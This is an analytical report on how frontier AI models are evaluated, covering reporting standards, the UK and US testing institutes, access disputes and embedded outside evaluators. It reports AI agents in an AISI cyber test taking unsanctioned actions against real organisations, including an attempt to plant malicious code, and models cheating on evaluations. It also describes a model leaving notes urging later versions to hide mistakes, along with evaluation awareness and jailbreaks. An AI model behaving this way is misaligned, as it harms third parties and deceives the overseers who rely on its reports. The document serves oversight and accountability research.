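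Graders can also disagree because they assess different things. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the rating site AI Lab Watch, which covers wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### One virology score, read item by item

Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM reporting standard in 2025 to help readers judge whether to believe a particular test result, which an overall mark does little to help with. STREAM lists what a developer should report about each test of dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison with people or another baseline, and the interpretation.

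Claude Opus 5's score of 0.59 on virology questions is a good example, and the table presents it in STREAM's order. The experts' average of 0.221 comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems that researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere published in 2025.

| What STREAM asks a developer to report | What an outside reader can check | What an outside reader cannot check |
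|---|---|---|
| The threat, what the test measures, the score that would cause concern, and a sample question | That the model scored far above the expert average | Whether the knowledge tested is what holds a weapon maker back |
| Number of questions, source of the answers, and how the developer graded responses | The test's published design | Whether the answers to the secret questions are right, and whether the grading was accurate |
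| Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and number of attempts | Whether the stated set-up resembles a serious attacker's | Whether better prompts or tools would have raised the score |
| Average and best results, number of runs, and uncertainty | Whether the gap is too large to be chance | The scores of checkpoints that Anthropic did not report |
| Who the experts were, what help they had, and how hard they tried | The published account of how the experts took the test | How the same experts would do with more time or with colleagues |
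| The conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreement among staff | Whether the conclusion follows from the published results | Whether anyone objected and went unmentioned |

If Anthropic used all 322 questions, a score of 0.59 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.64, so chance cannot explain the model's lead over the experts. Precision matters more for the model's score of 0.802 on a long virus task, which is barely above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. Without an estimate of the uncertainty, a reader can't tell whether the model would probably score above the threshold again if the test were repeated.

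To repeat the virology test, an outsider would need the secret questions and access to the model with its biology classifiers switched off. A report that followed STREAM completely would provide neither. It would describe what Anthropic did and make contradictions easier to notice, but readers would still have to trust Anthropic about the score. That is fairly easy in this case, because a high score on a dangerous subject is awkward for a developer to admit. A low score would deserve more suspicion, and the section on elicitation would matter most in that case.

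### The claims that are hardest to repeat

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argued that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. They called this an "evidential inversion", because in most of machine learning a bolder claim needs more reproducible evidence. In their ranking, an ordinary image-recognition result has low to moderate consequences and is highly reproducible. A summary saying that outside testers found a model gives no added help with weapons has very high consequences, and is usually published as prose without a protocol. A developer's conclusion that its model poses little systemic risk comes last, with reproducibility "near zero".

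The authors distinguish a description of a model, such as its score on a test, from the claim that it is safe enough to release. Checking a claim of safety requires the reason for the threshold as well as the score, and developers rarely publish that reason. The authors' example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk report, and AISI tested the model independently. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report, and outsiders could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety. The authors consider this the most cooperative disclosure currently available.

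The ranking is their own judgement, and the transparency index supports only part of it. Twelve companies published capability results, but only four published risk results. The gap in reproducibility is tiny because only two companies published code and prompts for their capability tests, and one did for its risk tests. The index is therefore good evidence that developers disclose less about risks than about capabilities, but weak evidence that their risk tests are harder to reproduce than their capability tests.

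Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, to require authors to list each safety claim in a paper, along with the evidence needed to check it and one of three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone gets the prompts, code, grading rules and model version | Full ordinary scientific support |
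| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors see it, and the public gets a summary and reasons for the secrecy | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | No outside reviewer sees it, and the authors explain why | Background only, never "below the threshold" or "safe to release" |

Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how the test differed from ordinary use. The claim at the start of this report, that a model gives "no meaningful help" with bioweapons, would normally need controlled disclosure. A developer that refused to show its evidence to a panel could still mention the result but could not use it to justify a release.

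### Misuse, trade secrets, cost and authority

Publishing a full test of weapons uplift could help an attacker, and the proposal's controlled level addresses that risk well. Medical ethics boards already review patient records that nobody may publish, and software security teams examine flaws before the public hears about them. The controlled level works less well for tests too dangerous for even a panel to see. Under the proposal, a claim based on such a test loses its force, however good the test was. That seems right for a scientific paper, because readers cannot tell a good secret test from a bad one, but a government that has to make a decision may still want to use the result.

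Trade secrets are easier to handle in principle. The panel would work under confidentiality agreements in a secure environment, without keeping copies, and a single reviewer could assess material that is commercially sensitive but harmless. Academics who had received funding from a frontier developer in the previous two years could not join. But the field is small, so few people understand these tests and have no ties to the companies, and a developer may doubt that a reviewer can forget a useful technique. Developers could also use commercial secrecy as an excuse to avoid public disclosure. The panel would need to be willing to reject that excuse, and the proposal does let it move a paper to a more open level.

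Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a pilot with five papers would take 200 to 300 hours of panel time, or about 6 to 12 hours per paper for each of the five to seven members. The estimate leaves out the secure computers and legal work, which they expect government institutes or other hosts to cover. Ten hours is enough for a member to read the prompts and a sample of the logs, but far too little to repeat a serious test, so the panel's review would be closer to an informed second reading than to replication.

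Their own invented example illustrates this limit. A panel finds a claim about weapons uplift "adequately supported", although the testers used only simple prompts and did not control for evaluation awareness. The panel publishes both weaknesses as caveats, but a cautious minister might reasonably conclude that they leave the claim inadequately supported.

The most serious problem is that NeurIPS can reject a paper but has no power over a system card on a company's website, where developers make most of their release claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still want the prestige of peer review, and that a company's refusal to show its evidence is informative. Both points are fair, but neither brings the Opus 5 card under the conference's rules. The proposal would probably do more good if a government or a large customer adopted its three levels and refused to accept a restricted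 claim as grounds for release. A conference could try the scheme first, and the easiest part, the list of claims, doesn't need a panel.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

A document can include every prompt and score but omit who paid for the test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%, and many people took this as a sign of a sudden advance.

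OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's paper did not mention this until a revision around the day OpenAI announced o3. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about it. In January 2025 one contributor complained publicly, and Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six others had been unaware of OpenAI's access. Some of them were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known.

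Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the group had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it broke this promise. The lack of disclosure did harm readers of the 25% figure, who could not take OpenAI's access into account.

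Epoch then published an account of the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 so that it could check for an unfair advantage. Epoch also promised to be more open about future partnerships. In April 2025 it tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The earlier figure may still have been accurate, since OpenAI may have used more computing power, a different set of problems and a different version of the model. But in December readers had only the score from OpenAI, which had paid for the test.

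A document study could easily miss a case like this, because researchers can mark an omission only if their list includes the missing item. Wan and colleagues' 100 indicators cover the outside parties that a developer hires to assess risks, but not who paid for a benchmark or who saw the answers beforehand. Adding those two questions would take very little work. Wan and colleagues disclosed their own interests, including that one author left the project when hired by Google, one of the companies they score.

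## Case reports: government testing institutes

Epoch's trouble over FrontierMath began with funding from the company whose model it was measuring. A government institute does not need funding from AI companies, but it does need access to their models, and neither Britain nor the United States has given its institute a legal right to that access. Most public information about these institutes comes from official accounts, letters to and from Parliament, and press reports, some of which rely on unnamed officials. These sources can show how an arrangement fails, but two institutes are too few to show how often such failures happen.

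### Two institutes without legal powers

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and has kept it inside a ministry. The American centre opened that same month under the name US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now called CAISSI. The British figures below come from AISI's *About* page, and the American budget comes from the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

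| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, or about $88 million | About $10 million |
| How it gets models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Main subjects | Misuse, safeguards, and whether people can control AI systems | National security risks, voluntary standards, foreign models |

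Press figures can make the funding gap between AISI and the American centre look much bigger than it is. The Indian Express, which carried a New York Times profile of AISI, compared £360 million of government backing for AISI with the American centre's $10 million for one year. The £360 million is probably a total for several years, since AISI gets £66 million a year. On an annual basis, AISI has nearly nine times as much money as the American centre, not the 48 times that the press figures imply. DSIT, AISI's parent ministry, confirms in its annual report that AISI has over 100 technical staff. Those below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of the technical staff turned down far more from AI companies.

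Neither government needed a new law to change its institute's name or emphasis. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, though Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, still told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later dropped "safety" from the American name while complaining about regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the American centre's main role stayed roughly the same. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported one clear addition, a duty to look for backdoors and other hidden dangers in foreign adversaries' AI.

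In July 2025, the government was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied on its behalf, in *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use. Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it does not help AISI to see a frontier model before anyone uses it.

### How a test works and what stays private

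AISI chooses models to test that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones. If the developer agrees, AISI's staff get the model before release, sometimes with its protective filters off so they can measure its full ability. In other tests, the filters stay on and the staff try to defeat them. The New York Times watched four staff members send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

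AISI then tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the problems and reports back. This exchange can make a model safer even if the public never hears of it. But AISI's researchers do not learn how the company trained the model, so they have to infer much from its behaviour.

AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview only six days after Anthropic announced the model, but most results from its first years did not name the models tested. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had by then published only two detailed evaluations, while it had made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymous models or get them to do illicit tasks. Every model was vulnerable, and AISI recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about 3% of attempts. Because the models were anonymous, a hospital or bank choosing a model could not tell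 which of the 22 to avoid.

techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) described a later publication that combined results from over 30 models to show general trends. Over the same period, the titles and summaries on the AI Security Institute's *Blog* named only five models as the subjects of evaluations. AISI has been more open since April 2026, with posts on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

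Some of this secrecy is sensible. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards should stay private at least until the developer has fixed the fault. Anonymity may also be a condition of access, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies to a given omission. Readers also cannot treat AISI's silence about a model as bad news, because they do not know which models it has tested. AISI could fix both problems by listing every model it has tested, with the date and a short reason for anything it withholds.

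In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. Less is public about the American consortium run by NIST, a group of companies and universities that works on AI measurement and once had about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

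### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. It gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including a failed attempt to get malicious code into public software. AISI found no resulting harm.

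Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, partly with automated scans and partly by hand, and listed 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in one of its 35. These rates are poor estimates of how either model behaves in ordinary use. The filters were off, and most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the nine runs are far from independent.

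The most useful part of the report is AISI's account of its own mistakes. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, which misled the model into treating the task as impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the models what they must not do online. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing weaker models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its monitoring was not designed to watch a test in progress, and the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI also had some warning, since it had announced on 21 July that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

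Before publishing in August, AISI notified GitHub, the software platform where much of this happened, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI said that staff would have to justify internet access for each test, that it was introducing live monitoring, and that it would check beforehand that tasks were solvable. It also began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October it posted an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and on 23 October it posted a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

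AISI's admission that it set up the test badly is easy to believe, because an institute gains little by admitting this. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, which gives readers a second source. AISI's list of its own errors also makes it unlikely that the incident was a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' tools were. Some commentators suspected this, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the 35-page technical report.

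Other passages present AISI more favourably than the facts justify. AISI called the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although the evaluation was testing hacking skill and a general security alarm revealed the problem. AISI also said that it intended METR to review the incident independently, with the scope still under discussion. This is much better than no review, but AISI chose its own reviewer, as Gujarat's factories did, when a parliamentary committee could have made the choice.

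### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI had never had complete access to developers' models. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at the summit where Britain launched AISI. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*.

In June 2026 the American government became a second obstacle when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the government believed it had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, but it argued that the risk was no different from that of other models on the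 market. AISI had already seen both models. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access before release.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* described this as the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from its pre-release testing. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, reported that some officials in London suspected the White House had requested the exclusion but could not confirm it. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

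On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Business Standard carried a Bloomberg story in which a British official confirmed the report.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, described the earlier case in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, published that month. He wrote that when Mythos 5.1 was released, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". AISI had, however, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter showed that AISI had not been singled out, but de Zoete did not say who had made the decision.

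The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the claim from Reuters, which had no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express noted that he did not name all of them. Argon is a Google model, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his one example did not confirm the reversal. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the safeguards off, are better evidence that OpenAI was cooperating by then.

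Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so AISI may have gone without any particular model for a longer or shorter time.

### The American case for going first

US officials explained that they wanted to be sure American models were secure before sharing them with partners, and one told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That statement is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra, unless American agencies had finished their own tests first each time.

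The reason itself is respectable. Every additional tester that holds a model with its filters off adds another place where someone could steal it or a test could go wrong, and AISI's July incident was a recent example. American agencies may also know of weaknesses in their own networks that they would not want even an ally to find with a new model. The reported request was for AISI to wait its turn, which is much milder than June's order against all foreign nationals.

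Waiting still makes a finding less useful if it matters mainly before release. Once a model is on sale, AISI can use it as any customer can, but it needs the developer's help to remove the filters. American reviewers also lose the chance for a second team to notice what they missed. If criminals could use a model against networks in any country, it is probably safer for both institutes to test it at the same time under agreed security rules.

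The dispute also shows that outsiders can infer little from a missing evaluation. AISI had no pre-release result for Mythos 5.1 because of a decision about access, not because of how dangerous the model was. Counting AISI's published warnings by company would have made Anthropic look better for withholding the model from AISI.

Dependence on goodwill could also make an institute timid. AISI's incident report attributed most of the misbehaviour to an Anthropic model, and within weeks Anthropic left AISI out of a release. There is no evidence that the report was the cause, and Anthropic also excluded every other foreign organisation, which suggests that it was not. AISI did not become noticeably quieter, either. On 28 September, four days after the Politico story, it announced that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders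 would not know if an institute had withheld a finding.

A British law could deal with reluctant developers by making early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could not comply if an American export order forbade the testing. Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### American tests of Chinese models

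The American centre's neutrality is most doubtful when it tests Chinese models, because Lutnick told it to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built privately by the centre and its partners. It concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance and security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

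Even if all of these figures are accurate, the comparison could still favour the American side. A well-known jailbreak works best on models whose developers have not trained against it, so it measures resistance to a casual attacker. AISI, which tries harder, found a way past the safeguards of every model it tested. The 94% and 8% therefore reflect a real difference in how much effort an attack takes, but they do not show that the American models are secure. The centre also measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Buyers can fairly ask about this, but a test of one government's narratives is unlikely to reveal problems in models from another country.

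DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which makes this work easier to check than most. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same models and repeat the public benchmarks, but not the private ones. AISI separately found that open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks, by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by less since then. This finding agrees with the claim of a lag but gives little support to Lutnick's broader conclusion.

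In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. A joint report is weaker evidence than two separate ones. Evaluators in both countries also use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so they may share some mistakes. A check by Singapore's institute would add more confidence, and one by China's would be the most persuasive if it reached the same result.

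What the centre chooses to publish matters more than any flaw in a single test. If it publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but reports those of American models only to the White House, readers will get a distorted picture even if the figures are accurate. The centre could avoid this by running the same tests on both countries' models and publishing both sets of results on the same terms.

### Public duty and political direction

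The AI Security Institute argues that state evaluators can draw on national security information. This advantage is difficult to copy, and the argument is strong for weapons risks. A private tester may know that a model gives a correct answer about a pathogen without knowing whether that answer supplies what real weapons programmes lack. But outsiders cannot examine the most valuable part of such a judgement, so readers have to trust the institute's competence and motives, as Hardwig described. The judgement also receives very little of the public criticism that Longino wanted.

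AISI also has the advantage of not relying on client fees. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic but sold his stake after joining. Other kinds of ties remain. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now advises the prime minister, so she has ties to both a company that AISI tests and the politician who uses its results. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and they are less worrying when they are public, as hers are.

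Ministers and MPs can question a public institute, at least in principle. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Unlike a private evaluator's customers, committees can ask such questions in public, but they too depend on getting an answer.

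Political influence is harder to detect than a financial conflict of interest. In November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that they believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read that caveat aloud to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter was also politically useful to him, since he wants an international agreement on AI to be the main achievement of Britain's G20 presidency. The American centre's report on DeepSeek was equally useful to Lutnick in Washington, where Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Neither case is evidence that anyone altered a finding. Findings that are awkward for the government that paid for them deserve more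 weight, and AISI's incident report is the clearest example so far.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that AISI could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also want it to help build a market of British testing firms, so that less depends on early access to new models. But AISI is less convincing as an honest broker while it needs one superpower's permission to test that country's models, and a larger market would not help much if its firms could not get the models either. AISI could take the more modest step of publishing each request it makes for a model, with the date and the developer's answer. That would need no new law, and it would give MPs the list of refusals they asked for in 2024.

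## Case reports: outside evaluators working inside AI companies

AISI usually sees a model shortly before its release and learns little about how the company trained it. But in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let a few private groups work as embedded evaluators, with access to internal records and at least some staff. Most of these groups study whether AI systems could escape human control. Their embedded work has only just begun, so there is much more evidence about its terms than its results. METR has also reviewed companies' claims with more limited access since 2025, and those reviews are better evidence of what outsiders can find.

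### Why a test of the finished model is not enough

Until recently, companies usually called in outside evaluators only when a model was almost ready for release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. OpenAI has given outsiders early checkpoints since GPT-4, but it also scheduled these tests around launches. Some evaluators had more than 20 working days, others had less than a week, and some got no access before release.

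METR argued as early as January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public can use them. A company's staff use its newest models to write code and run experiments, sometimes for months before customers can, so a fault could do damage inside the company before the model is released.

Evaluation awareness is another reason to look beyond the finished model, because repeating a test does not help if the model recognises it every time. Apollo Research (2026), which specialises in studying deceptive behaviour by AI models, therefore wanted evaluators to have deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

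Training records can settle some questions that test results cannot. If a model never resists when testers try to switch it off, it may have no tendency to resist, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that particular test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies such resistance, pointed out that only someone with the training data can tell which.

Earlier checkpoints are useful for a similar reason. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave notes advising its future versions to hide mistakes from users. If the final version doesn't show that behaviour, training may have removed it or only made the model better at hiding it. An evaluator with the checkpoints and the record of what training rewarded can look for when the behaviour appeared and what happened to it afterwards.

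A developer could do all of this itself, and Apollo Research conceded that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders do. But it argued that outsiders can read sensitive material and publish only their conclusion, which gives the public a check without revealing secrets to competitors. It also argued that detecting scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) takes different skills from building models, and that one evaluator can use those skills at several companies. Apollo acknowledged that this last benefit depends on outside reviews of training becoming normal practice.

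The argument is persuasive, but a reader who gets only the conclusion has to trust Apollo instead of the developer. That is an improvement only if the contract let Apollo see enough, left it free to disagree, and allows it to say what it did not see.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a non-profit research group, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table combines the terms reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash means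 that none of the four sources gives the term.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 6 | 6 | – | – | – |
| Duration | – | 4 months | – | 6 weeks from early December | – |
| Access to systems | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and transcripts | Model internals during training |
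| Access to staff | Much like a colleague's | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available | – | – | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Who sets the questions | METR | Four claims agreed with OpenAI | METR, within the chosen run | Agreed subject, with some of Transluce's own tests | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | – | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
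| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Veto on publication | None | None on conclusions, but limits on using what staff say | – | None on the report, but no results on internal-only models | – |
| Right to describe the limits | Yes, including whether redactions were justified | Yes | – | Yes, including requests that OpenAI refused | – |

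METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly the broadest. At OpenAI, METR can choose its questions about the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results), but OpenAI chose the run. A planned second assessment would examine whether OpenAI's monitoring detects misbehaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that the scope of this assessment was still under discussion.

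Goodfire differs from the other three because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it should not count as a fourth independent check.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms. If Transluce finds a dangerous fault in such a model, it cannot tell the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. This is a real safeguard, but everyone with the information will be either part of OpenAI's governance or under contract to the company.

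### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. At the middle level, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can demand redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, which has similar publication rights and gives access resembling an employee's.

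According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic also said that an evaluator of frontier models must have expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio lacks that freedom at the lowest tier, so its review does not yet meet Anthropic's own conditions for a full outside evaluation. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

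Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Negotiation evidently affects these terms, and METR has more bargaining power than a small evaluator that needs its first contract.

### What an employee may tell an evaluator

Much of what goes wrong in an organisation is never written down. A researcher might mention that the team skipped a test to meet a deadline, or that nobody reads the alerts from a monitoring system. Anthropic's staff can tell METR these things the way they would tell a colleague who works on the same risks. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is much more formal.

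Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. It works well enough for the skipped test, because Apollo can look for the missing results, but badly for a remark about pressure from managers, which leaves no record to check. Readers might then learn only that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

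OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management would probably hesitate to come forward. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would address this problem directly.

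Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because staff can point out an evaluator's blind spots. Internal messages would also help, because people wrote them before they knew an outsider would read them.

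OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and have a way to obtain company statements about things they learn informally. The company also said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The last point is fair for a first attempt, but Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier, so OpenAI had at least one example to follow.

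### The pledge and the pilot

The critics had in mind a promise from 12 September, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Anthropic in committing to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says plainly that its own access is not comparable. Its statement carries more weight than a critic's because Transluce benefits from good relations with OpenAI.

OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the programme could plausibly satisfy the accord. But OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He still welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside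 assurance, answered that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models. Assessors could have deep access to the systems they see and still have less access than an employee.

Small teams are a problem at both companies. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His comments appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

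A rough calculation suggests where he is right. If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 transcripts, reading 3,000 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of seeing it. Six people who each read 50 a day could do this in ten working days. If the fault appears once in 100,000 transcripts, the same chance would require reading 300,000, which would take them about four years. A small team can therefore say something useful about common faults by reading transcripts, but for rare ones it has to rely on automated searches, which may miss the same faults that the company's own monitoring missed.

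### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over their contact with outsiders. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. A week before the dismissals, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with that person.

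OpenAI said that an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and it denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. As Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but it gave no specifics in public.

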